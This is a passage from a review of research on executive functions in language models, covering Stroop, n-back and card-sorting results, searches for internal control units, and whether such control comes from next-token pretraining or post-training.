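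However, models in Gong's study usually accepted only 4% of ordinary letters at 2-back, so the false-alarm rate probably depends on the prompt or the choice of models.

The Stroop results also only partly resembled people's. In this text version, one label gave the word and another gave the colour to report. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models gave the word instead of the colour on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

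Averaging across models can also hide interference, because models that answer the flanker test at random score equally badly on congruent and incongruent rows. Among the 18 models that beat chance on congruent rows, the gap between the two scores was 31.9 points larger than in people.

Across all 13 tests, larger models were not consistently more like people. Large models came much closer to people than smaller models did on the Stroop test, but they made more false alarms than smaller models on 2-back and fewer than people on go/no-go. These comparisons are uncertain because there were only nine large models. The 95% interval for the difference between large models and people ran from −3.1 to 14.2 points for the Stroop effect and from 9.5 to 64.4 points for false alarms on 2-back.

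During the memory tests, the text stayed in the models' input, so some of their scores don't mean what the same scores would mean for people. The models recalled 13.5 of 16 words after a list was first presented, while people recalled 7.2. People improved with repetition and the models did not, but the models had little to learn because the list was still in their input.

The models were also worse than people at judging their own answers. The researchers measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57. The models' internal probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than their stated confidence did, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.57 in the 41 models with enough data.

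When models had to bet on their answers, 37 of the 54 always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B got 86.7% of the answers right but bet low every time. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, many models kept choosing the same letter, whichever amount it stood for. In these tests, as in Gong's n-back experiments, models had useful information that did not guide their responses.

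### Whether the tests fall into groups

The researchers then gave each model one score per test and looked for common patterns across the 54 models and 13 tests. They used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This component explained 39% of the variation. If the tests had been unrelated, each component would have explained about 1/13, or 8%. The first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

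After the researchers removed the effect of model size from every test, the first component still explained 27% of the variance, so size was not the whole explanation. A second component was only slightly stronger than chance would produce, and it changed when they resampled the model families. It contrasted n-back and flanker with betting and list recall, a division psychologists would not expect.

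The most direct test of separate abilities was whether the psychological groups helped to predict scores in new model families. To predict n-back in the Llama family, for example, the researchers used the other 22 families to estimate how the tests were related. They first predicted n-back from the general component of the other 12 tests. They then added the average of digit span and operation span, after removing what that component already explained. If the three tests share a working-memory ability, adding this average should improve the prediction.

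Across all tests and families, adding the group information reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. The researchers tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tests into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of them reduced the error at least as much. The psychological groups did better than most of the alternatives, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The researchers simulated 100 sets of scores, with grouping about as strong as in a human sample, to check whether their method could detect it. In 97 of the sets, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one. This comparison would probably have detected grouping in the models' scores if it had been as strong as in people's. The interval for the reduction in error is a weaker test, since it excluded zero in only 26 of the simulations.

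Individual correlations also differ from the human pattern. Digit span and n-back correlated at 0.32 in people but 0.08 in the models, even though the models' scores were highly reliable. Digit span and Stroop correlated at 0.44 in the models and 0.06 in a different group of people. In these models, digit span is more closely related to a test of cognitive control than to another memory test, the opposite of what a working-memory factor would produce. The scores' shared dependence on model size may explain part of this.

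A broader comparison is less conclusive. For five of the tests, the researchers had scores from 345 people who took all of them. They calculated how much higher the average correlation was between tests in the same group than between tests in different groups. It was 0.16 higher in people and 0.02 lower in the models, but the 95% interval for the difference between people and models ran from −0.10 to 0.37, which includes zero. The models may therefore have no such groups, or groups that are weaker than or different from those in people.

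No people took the text versions of these tests, so any difference between models and people may come from the format rather than from how they think. For example, a text Stroop test states the ink colour in words, so the test-taker does not have to see it. The researchers also did not check whether the models had seen the material in training, and they tested no closed models.

### Closed models and a human comparison

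Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three neuropsychological tests. One was card sorting, and another was Raven's matrices, which tests abstract reasoning by asking for the missing part of a pattern. The third tested spatial working memory by having the models find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they had found empty. Eleven people took the memory and card-sorting tests for comparison.

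The models' average over the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. This is compatible with a general ability, but it doesn't show how the three tests relate to one another. Haznitrama and colleagues also looked for evidence that card sorting measures flexibility specifically. Card-sorting scores correlated at 0.24 with a test of how much an earlier, different task disrupts a model's answers. With ten models, this result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.76, so it is hardly evidence for or against a shared ability.

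The result was clearer on the memory test, where people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models could always see theirs, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. People mainly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble reading the pictures or using information they already had. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score in one condition from 0.63 to 0.99.

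Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with roughly the same conditions as people. Their patterns of difficulty correlated with the human pattern at 0.72 and 0.79, while the median correlation between two people was 0.79. The other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative. Even the two models that matched people closely could be using different mechanisms from those in people.

### Looking for a control system inside

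Correlations between scores cannot show whether abilities share a mechanism or only a common cause, such as model size. Brain research offers another approach. In people, a set of frontal and parietal regions becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task, including memory problems, arithmetic and logic puzzles. Neuroscientists call these regions the multiple demand network and link them to working memory, attention and cognitive control. If a language model has a similar general system, it should have units that support many demanding tasks.

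Neuroscientists find such regions with a localizer, which compares activity during a task that uses the network with activity during a similar task that uses it less. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 18 models. It found units that respond selectively to language, and disabling these units impaired the models' performance on language tasks. EPFL's announcement of the work, *New preprint* (2025), also reported units that mirrored the multiple demand network and the network people use to think about other minds.

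A follow-up did not support the claim about multiple demand. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They located multiple demand units by comparing responses to hard and easy arithmetic, then disabled the 1% that responded most. This lowered mathematics scores no more than disabling random units did. On one mathematics benchmark, disabling the least active units lowered scores significantly more.

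Disabling the multiple demand units also impaired reasoning about other people's beliefs more than disabling the units chosen for that ability did. This alone might suggest a control system that serves both kinds of task, but the multiple demand units were no more important than random ones for mathematics, where a general control system should also matter.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports 586 units that respond more to multi-step arithmetic than to stories about people and objects. These units were much less selective than the model's language units (*d′* of 0.54 compared with 1.39). A unit can respond more to arithmetic because it involves numbers, even if the unit doesn't control anything.

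The best evidence of organisation inside models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the importance of each neuron (one number inside a feed-forward network) as

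importance ≈ (*a*₁ − *a*₂) × ∂*D*/∂*a*

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the neuron's activations on the two versions, and *D* is how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. The derivative estimates how much *D* changes when the activation changes. A neuron therefore matters if it responds differently to the two versions and that difference affects the answer.

Han and colleagues then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. On average, two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different areas. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks in other areas. In GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, language was separate from reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each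 other.

These models clearly have some internal specialisation, but the study does not identify executive functions. Han and colleagues linked formal reasoning to the multiple demand network because arithmetic, logic and code engage that network in people, but they did not test inhibition or switching. Formal reasoning neurons also lowered accuracy in the other areas by only 3.0 points, a smaller effect than one would expect from a general controller.

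However, the method could easily miss such a controller. A neuron that maintains the instruction to add would have the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The difference *a*₁ − *a*₂ would be zero, so the neuron would appear unimportant even if the model could not add without it.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, mapped the inside of Gemma 2 2B in more detail using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. They then grouped features that responded similarly across tasks into 270 "parcels", by analogy with brain regions. Some parcels had counterparts in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability lowered the likelihood of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

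This shows that the links between parcels and abilities have some causal basis. But the map depends partly on the categories Sun and colleagues started with. They took their list of abilities from existing research and arranged it in four levels inspired by a classification of educational goals, from perception to application. They do not suggest that the parcels are equivalent to brain regions, and the map does not show that one parcel controls responses across different executive function tests.

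Testing for a common control system would need a different comparison, such as showing a model the same coloured word twice, once with the instruction to name the colour and once with the instruction to read the word. The neurons whose activity differed would include any that hold the current rule. If changing those neurons also disrupted card sorting and go/no-go, but left the model able to read words and recognise colours, this would be much stronger evidence that the same system controls behaviour in all three tests.

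## Whether next-token training is the source

Even if researchers found one control system behind card sorting, go/no-go and the Stroop test, they would still have to find out which stage of training produced it. The hypothesis is that control comes from next-token pretraining, which rewards a model only for predicting text. If control appeared only after developers had rewarded the model for solving long problems, it would be close to what they were training for rather than a by-product of prediction.

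### Why prediction could reward control

Models learn largely from text by people who plan what they write and keep track of what they have written. If Leo has 15 points in a story and loses 3, he will probably have 12 in what follows. If a contract defines "vehicle" to include boats, every later clause will use that definition. To predict such texts well, a model has to update a total, or follow a new definition despite a strong habit of using the word's usual meaning.

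The benefit is easy to calculate for the choice between "a" and "an". In Hanna and Ameisen's list of 458 nouns, about 77% took "a" and 23% took "an". A model that knew only these proportions would have an average loss on the article of

−0.77 log 0.77 − 0.23 log 0.23 ≈ 0.54

A model that has already worked out the noun can bring this close to zero. Planning the noun therefore lowers the loss.

Planning lowers the loss only slightly, though. If a choice like this came up once in every 500 tokens, getting it right every time would reduce the average loss by about 0.001. Learning spelling, grammar and common facts reduces it far more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, because each kind needs its own way of working back from the goal, and that models learn it only after simpler ways of reducing the loss are exhausted. This would explain why their smaller models did not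 plan.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues more broadly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence.

There is also a mathematical argument that prediction is no obstacle to planning. The probability of any text *r* can be written as a product of next-token probabilities:

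*P*(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, …) = *P*(*r*₁) × *P*(*r*₂ | *r*₁) × *P*(*r*₃ | *r*₁, *r*₂) × …

A perfect next-token predictor would therefore produce carefully planned texts as often as people do. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this but point out that it concerns only what a predictor can represent, and that training might never find that predictor.

### How a model can learn to cheat

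During pretraining, a model always receives the correct preceding text, even if it predicted that text badly. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model later writes an answer, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes.

Critics of language models often point out that mistakes accumulate over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this a problem of execution, like the slips in long Tower of Hanoi solutions. The model may have learned a good plan, and a program that checks its work and backtracks might still recover it. They are more worried that teacher forcing could prevent the model from learning the plan at all.

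To test this, they designed a very simple path-finding task. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at the goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and there are two paths:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The model receives the individual steps of the paths in random order, such as 5→1, 3→9, 7→3, 1→8, 9→4, 7→5, followed by the start (7) and the goal (8). The easy solution is to work backwards from the goal. Only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and 7 leads to 5, so the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

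Teacher forcing offers an even easier way to predict most of that answer:

| Correct answer so far | Next number | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Work back from the goal |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the step that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the step that starts at 1 |

Only the first choice, between 3 and 5, requires looking ahead. Once the model is given the 5, it can look up each remaining number without working out where the path leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that picked up answers from its questioners.

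The cheat also makes the first choice harder to learn. Working back from the goal takes several operations in a row, and the model could have learned each one separately from the later numbers in the answer. But once it predicts those numbers by the cheat, training on them no longer helps it learn the operations. It then has to learn the whole backward procedure from the first number alone, where getting most of the procedure right is no better than guessing. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search, with no sign of progress before the right one.

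Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such problems: a small transformer, the large version of GPT-2 (already pretrained on text) and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All three learned to fit the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five.

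The researchers confirmed the cheat by giving the models a random first step. The models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba failed in the same way as the transformers, so the transformer's design cannot be the whole cause.

They then removed the cheat by replacing the correct answer in the model's input with a meaningless symbol, so that the model had to predict every number from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but on some of the easier graphs they learned it and solved new problems too. GPT-2 learned the last numbers of the path first, as it would if it were working back from the goal.

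A simpler change, having the models write the path in reverse from the goal to the start, worked better. Even models without pretraining then learned the task. They were still predicting the next token under teacher forcing, but each number now followed directly from the one before.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may decide on a character's backstory first and then invent a conflict that the backstory can resolve, but the conflict comes first in the finished novel. By the time a model has to predict the resolution, it has read both the conflict and the backstory, so it can learn to write plausible resolutions without learning that the novelist planned the conflict around the backstory.

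### When later words still teach planning

Later work has reproduced the failure. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that ordinary next-token training did no better than guessing on graphs with two paths, and recommends objectives that make a model look further ahead and back in the text. But *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) shows that models can learn the task with teacher forcing under other conditions, for example when the training set includes the same graph with different goals. That probably helps because only the goal then distinguishes one problem from another, so the model can hardly ignore it. The original failure therefore depended partly on how the researchers presented the problems.

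*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) proposes changing the training text instead of the objective. Its method copies information from later in a text to an earlier point, so that the goal appears before the steps that lead to it. Much ordinary writing already has this order. Recipes begin with the name of the dish, and reports often begin with their conclusions.

The cheat also works only on text in which each correct word reveals the next, as the 5 in the path reveals the 1. Seeing "an" is not enough to predict "accountant", so a model still has to work out the noun from the description. It therefore keeps learning from predicting the noun, and it can use the same work one token earlier to choose the article. Similarly, the small transformers that Wu and colleagues trained learned to calculate sines in advance, because nothing in the text revealed the sum they would later have to give.

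So next-token training can reward preparation when later words are hard to predict without it, but it gives little reward when a shortcut makes them easy to predict. Ordinary text contains both cases, which would explain why Hanna and Ameisen found some planning for articles and very little for couplets. This mix also makes the path-finding result weak evidence about pretraining as a whole, since those models were trained on one artificial task, while a language model learns from widely varied texts.

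Hanna and Ameisen describe another way teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. They suggest that reinforcement learning could put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model continues from its own words and may lose the reward because of an early mistake.

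### What tests of finished assistants leave open

Most of the behavioural studies cannot separate these possibilities because they used models that had already been through post-training. Vazquez tested ChatGPT, de Langis and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, and Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorts cards as well as people do, it may be using something it learned from predicting text, from human preferences, from rewarded solutions, or from all three.

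Post-training can also lower a score. In the scorekeeping test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower because of its habit of explaining. A base model might have failed the same test because it did not treat the prompt as a question to answer. Either score would be weak evidence of whether the model could keep a running total.

Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones does not solve the problem either. In one comparison, written reasoning nearly eliminated errors on flanker trials, but the ordinary models were assistants too, so the comparison left out the base model, which matters most for the hypothesis.

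### What base models can do

On two of their planning tasks, Hanna and Ameisen compared base versions of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the instruction-tuned versions they used in their main experiments.

The base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters wrote "an" where it was needed slightly more often than the instruction-tuned models of the same size. The models had therefore acquired the ability to choose between "a" and "an" before instruction tuning.

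The result was the opposite for "is" and "are". Both kinds of model usually wrote "are" correctly, but only the instruction-tuned models became reliable at writing "is" when a single animal remained. The base models could do the subtraction, since they wrote the correct number even after the wrong verb, but they did not use the result in time to choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, because choosing an article resembles ordinary text, while the animal problems involve mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasises.

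This is some of the most direct evidence on where latent planning comes from, and it points to a different stage of training for each task. But it covers only how often the models chose the right word. Hanna and Ameisen did not trace the circuits in the base models, so the base and instruction-tuned versions could be choosing "an" in different ways. Instruction tuning may also have taught the larger models to use a connection already formed in pretraining, rather than creating a new one.

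Working memory errors appear in base models too. Gong's n-back experiments included GPT-2 and Pythia, which have had no post-training, and lures misled the models much as they mislead people. Dong and colleagues' probing results also held in base models, but they are weaker evidence because the models may not have used the information the probes detected.

Some base models are also trained on text written by other models. Qwen2.5's developers, for example, used earlier instruction-tuned models to write some of its pretraining text. A model trained on such text still learns to predict the next token, but the text may come from an assistant whose developers rewarded it for reasoning well. Finding an ability in a recent base model therefore does not prove that ordinary human writing was enough to produce it.

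### Habits that reinforcement learning builds on

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt has probability *p* of containing some useful habit, such as checking the answer. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

If *p* is 10%, this is about 81%. If *p* is 0.1%, it is less than 2%, and the training program will seldom have anything to reward. What a model can learn from reinforcement learning should therefore depend strongly on what it does beforehand.

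Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found exactly such a difference between two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave both models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 4 and 25, for example, a player can make 79 as 25 × 3 + 4. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written attempts:

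- verification, such as checking that 75 + 4 really is 79
- backtracking, such as giving up on 25 × 4 because 100 is too far from the target
- setting subgoals, such as trying to make 75 first
- backward chaining, such as subtracting 4 from 79 to see what remains

Qwen already used habits such as backtracking and verification before reinforcement learning, and it improved greatly with that training. Llama mostly lacked these habits and improved much less. Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on examples of the habits, after which it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the habits mattered more than correct solutions. Backtracking and verification mattered most for Countdown.

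These habits are clearly connected to executive functions, since setting subgoals is part of planning and backtracking means abandoning an approach that has stopped working. One base model had them before anyone rewarded it for using them, which supports the hypothesis. But both models had learned by predicting the next token, and only one had the habits to any great extent. Prediction alone is therefore not enough, at least in models of this size, and the choice of training text matters.

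Gandhi and colleagues also tested this by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical text selected to be rich in the four habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. This result counts both for and against the by-product claim, because next-token prediction taught the habits, but from text chosen to teach them.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues sorted the steps taken by several reasoning models into recognisable kinds. They then added a pattern of activity to a base model whenever a particular kind of step was called for, without changing the model's parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, this closed up to 91% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although the researchers intervened on only about 12% of the tokens.

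The paper concludes that pretraining supplies most of the ways of reasoning, and that later training teaches the model when to use them. The 91% figure was the best result across several pairs of models, and the added activity may itself have contributed to the gain. Even so, a base model that could not carry out the steps would probably not have gained so much from such limited help.

For executive functions, knowing when to backtrack may matter more than knowing how, because recognizing the right moment is a matter of control rather than skill. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, most of the skill comes from pretraining and much of the control comes from reinforcement learning. In Baddeley and Hitch's terms, the base model would have many of the routines but lack some of the central executive that chooses between them.

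### Gates learned from a memory task

A transformer can also learn something like control without reading ordinary text. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*. Some theories of human working memory propose that circuits connecting the frontal lobes with deeper parts of the brain form two kinds of gate. An input gate determines what enters memory, and an output gate determines which stored items affect the next action. Earlier computer models of these circuits had gates because their designers built them in.

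Traylor and colleagues trained a small transformer on a task adapted from research on these gates. The model had to store items in separate places, update one without disturbing the others, and retrieve the right one later. It had no built-in gates, but during training its attention learned to do the jobs of both, marking which information to keep and selecting what was relevant when answering.

Training can produce a control mechanism in a transformer without anyone designing one, which answers one objection to the hypothesis. But these models learned from a task that requires selective updating, so it is unsurprising that they developed gates. Ordinary text puts much weaker pressure on a model to develop them, since it can predict most text without them. Xiong and colleagues found this kind of gap between a small transformer trained on memory tasks and much larger pretrained models.

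### The dispute over prediction loss

If pretraining produced most of the abilities that matter, models that predict text better should also be more capable. Pachocki's post in November 2026 started a public argument about this. It included the log-perplexity (average loss) of OpenAI's base models on the company's internal code. Pachocki proposed that developers compare their figures and agree on limits based on them.

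Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report the figures behind the argument:

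| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though they were barely better at predicting text.

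OpenAI's models show the same thing over a longer period. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI's models also became much better at planning during that period. GPT-5 solved about ten times as many of Corrêa and colleagues' problems as GPT-4.1. Better text prediction can hardly explain most of that difference.

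Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pretraining may therefore account for more of the improvement in recent models than it did in those of 2024 and 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two influences in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis predicted each model's score on a combined index of benchmarks from the loss of its base model and its release date:

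score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came without better prediction. Release date reflects everything other than loss that improved over those 18 months, so the analysis cannot show how much of the progress was due to post-training.

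Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about what to measure than about the source of these abilities. The scores are equally compatible with two explanations for o3's 22-point gain. Reinforcement learning may have created new abilities, or it may have taught the model to use abilities that it had acquired in pretraining but wasn't using. Pachocki's word "harnessing" suggests the second explanation, as do the experiments by Venhoff and colleagues. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly describes post-training as giving a model access to knowledge that it acquired in pretraining.

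Neither measure is specific to executive functions. A model can predict code better because it knows more programming libraries, without getting better at ignoring distractions. In an extreme case, Ivanov notes, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

### Following one model through training

To find out which stage of training produces control, researchers would need to give one model the same tests at many points in its training. They could test saved copies of it, called checkpoints, from throughout pretraining and from after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Hu and Frank did part of this when they tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B, but none of their tests was designed to measure executive functions.

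The tests would have to work equally well at every stage of training. A base model may not understand an instruction such as "name the colour of the ink", so researchers could show it a few completed examples and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. They could then measure interference at each checkpoint by calculating how much less probable the correct answer is on incongruent items than on congruent ones.

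A shrinking gap in performance between congruent and incongruent items would suggest improving control, if the model also does well on the congruent items. A model that has learned nothing yet also has almost no gap, because it does equally badly on both.

Scores would not be enough, since a base model may have a mechanism that it rarely uses. At each checkpoint, researchers would also have to intervene on the activations that seem to carry the current rule, and do so in several tasks. The combination could distinguish three cases:

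| Base model | After post-training | Likely source of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Controls its responses across tasks | Little change | Pretraining |
| Seldom does so, but interventions bring it out | Does so reliably | Pretraining for the mechanism, post-training for its use |
| Does not do so, even with interventions | Does so reliably | Post-training |

The third case would be the hardest to establish, because researchers might simply have failed to find the right intervention.

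Two comparisons would make the results more convincing. A post-trained model has had more training in total than its base model, so researchers should also train a copy of the base model on the same amount of additional ordinary text. And because developers often add more mathematics, code and worked solutions towards the end of pretraining, researchers should test the model just before and after that change. If control appeared only afterwards, those texts would be a better explanation than next-token prediction in general. Training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the worked solutions and one without, would show whether the solutions were responsible in that model.

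Such a study is possible with models like OLMo, whose developers publish the training data and many checkpoints. It is much harder with the leading systems, because their developers do not release the base models. Outside researchers can therefore trace where control comes from only in weaker models, and have to infer from those what happened in the models that do best on the tests.
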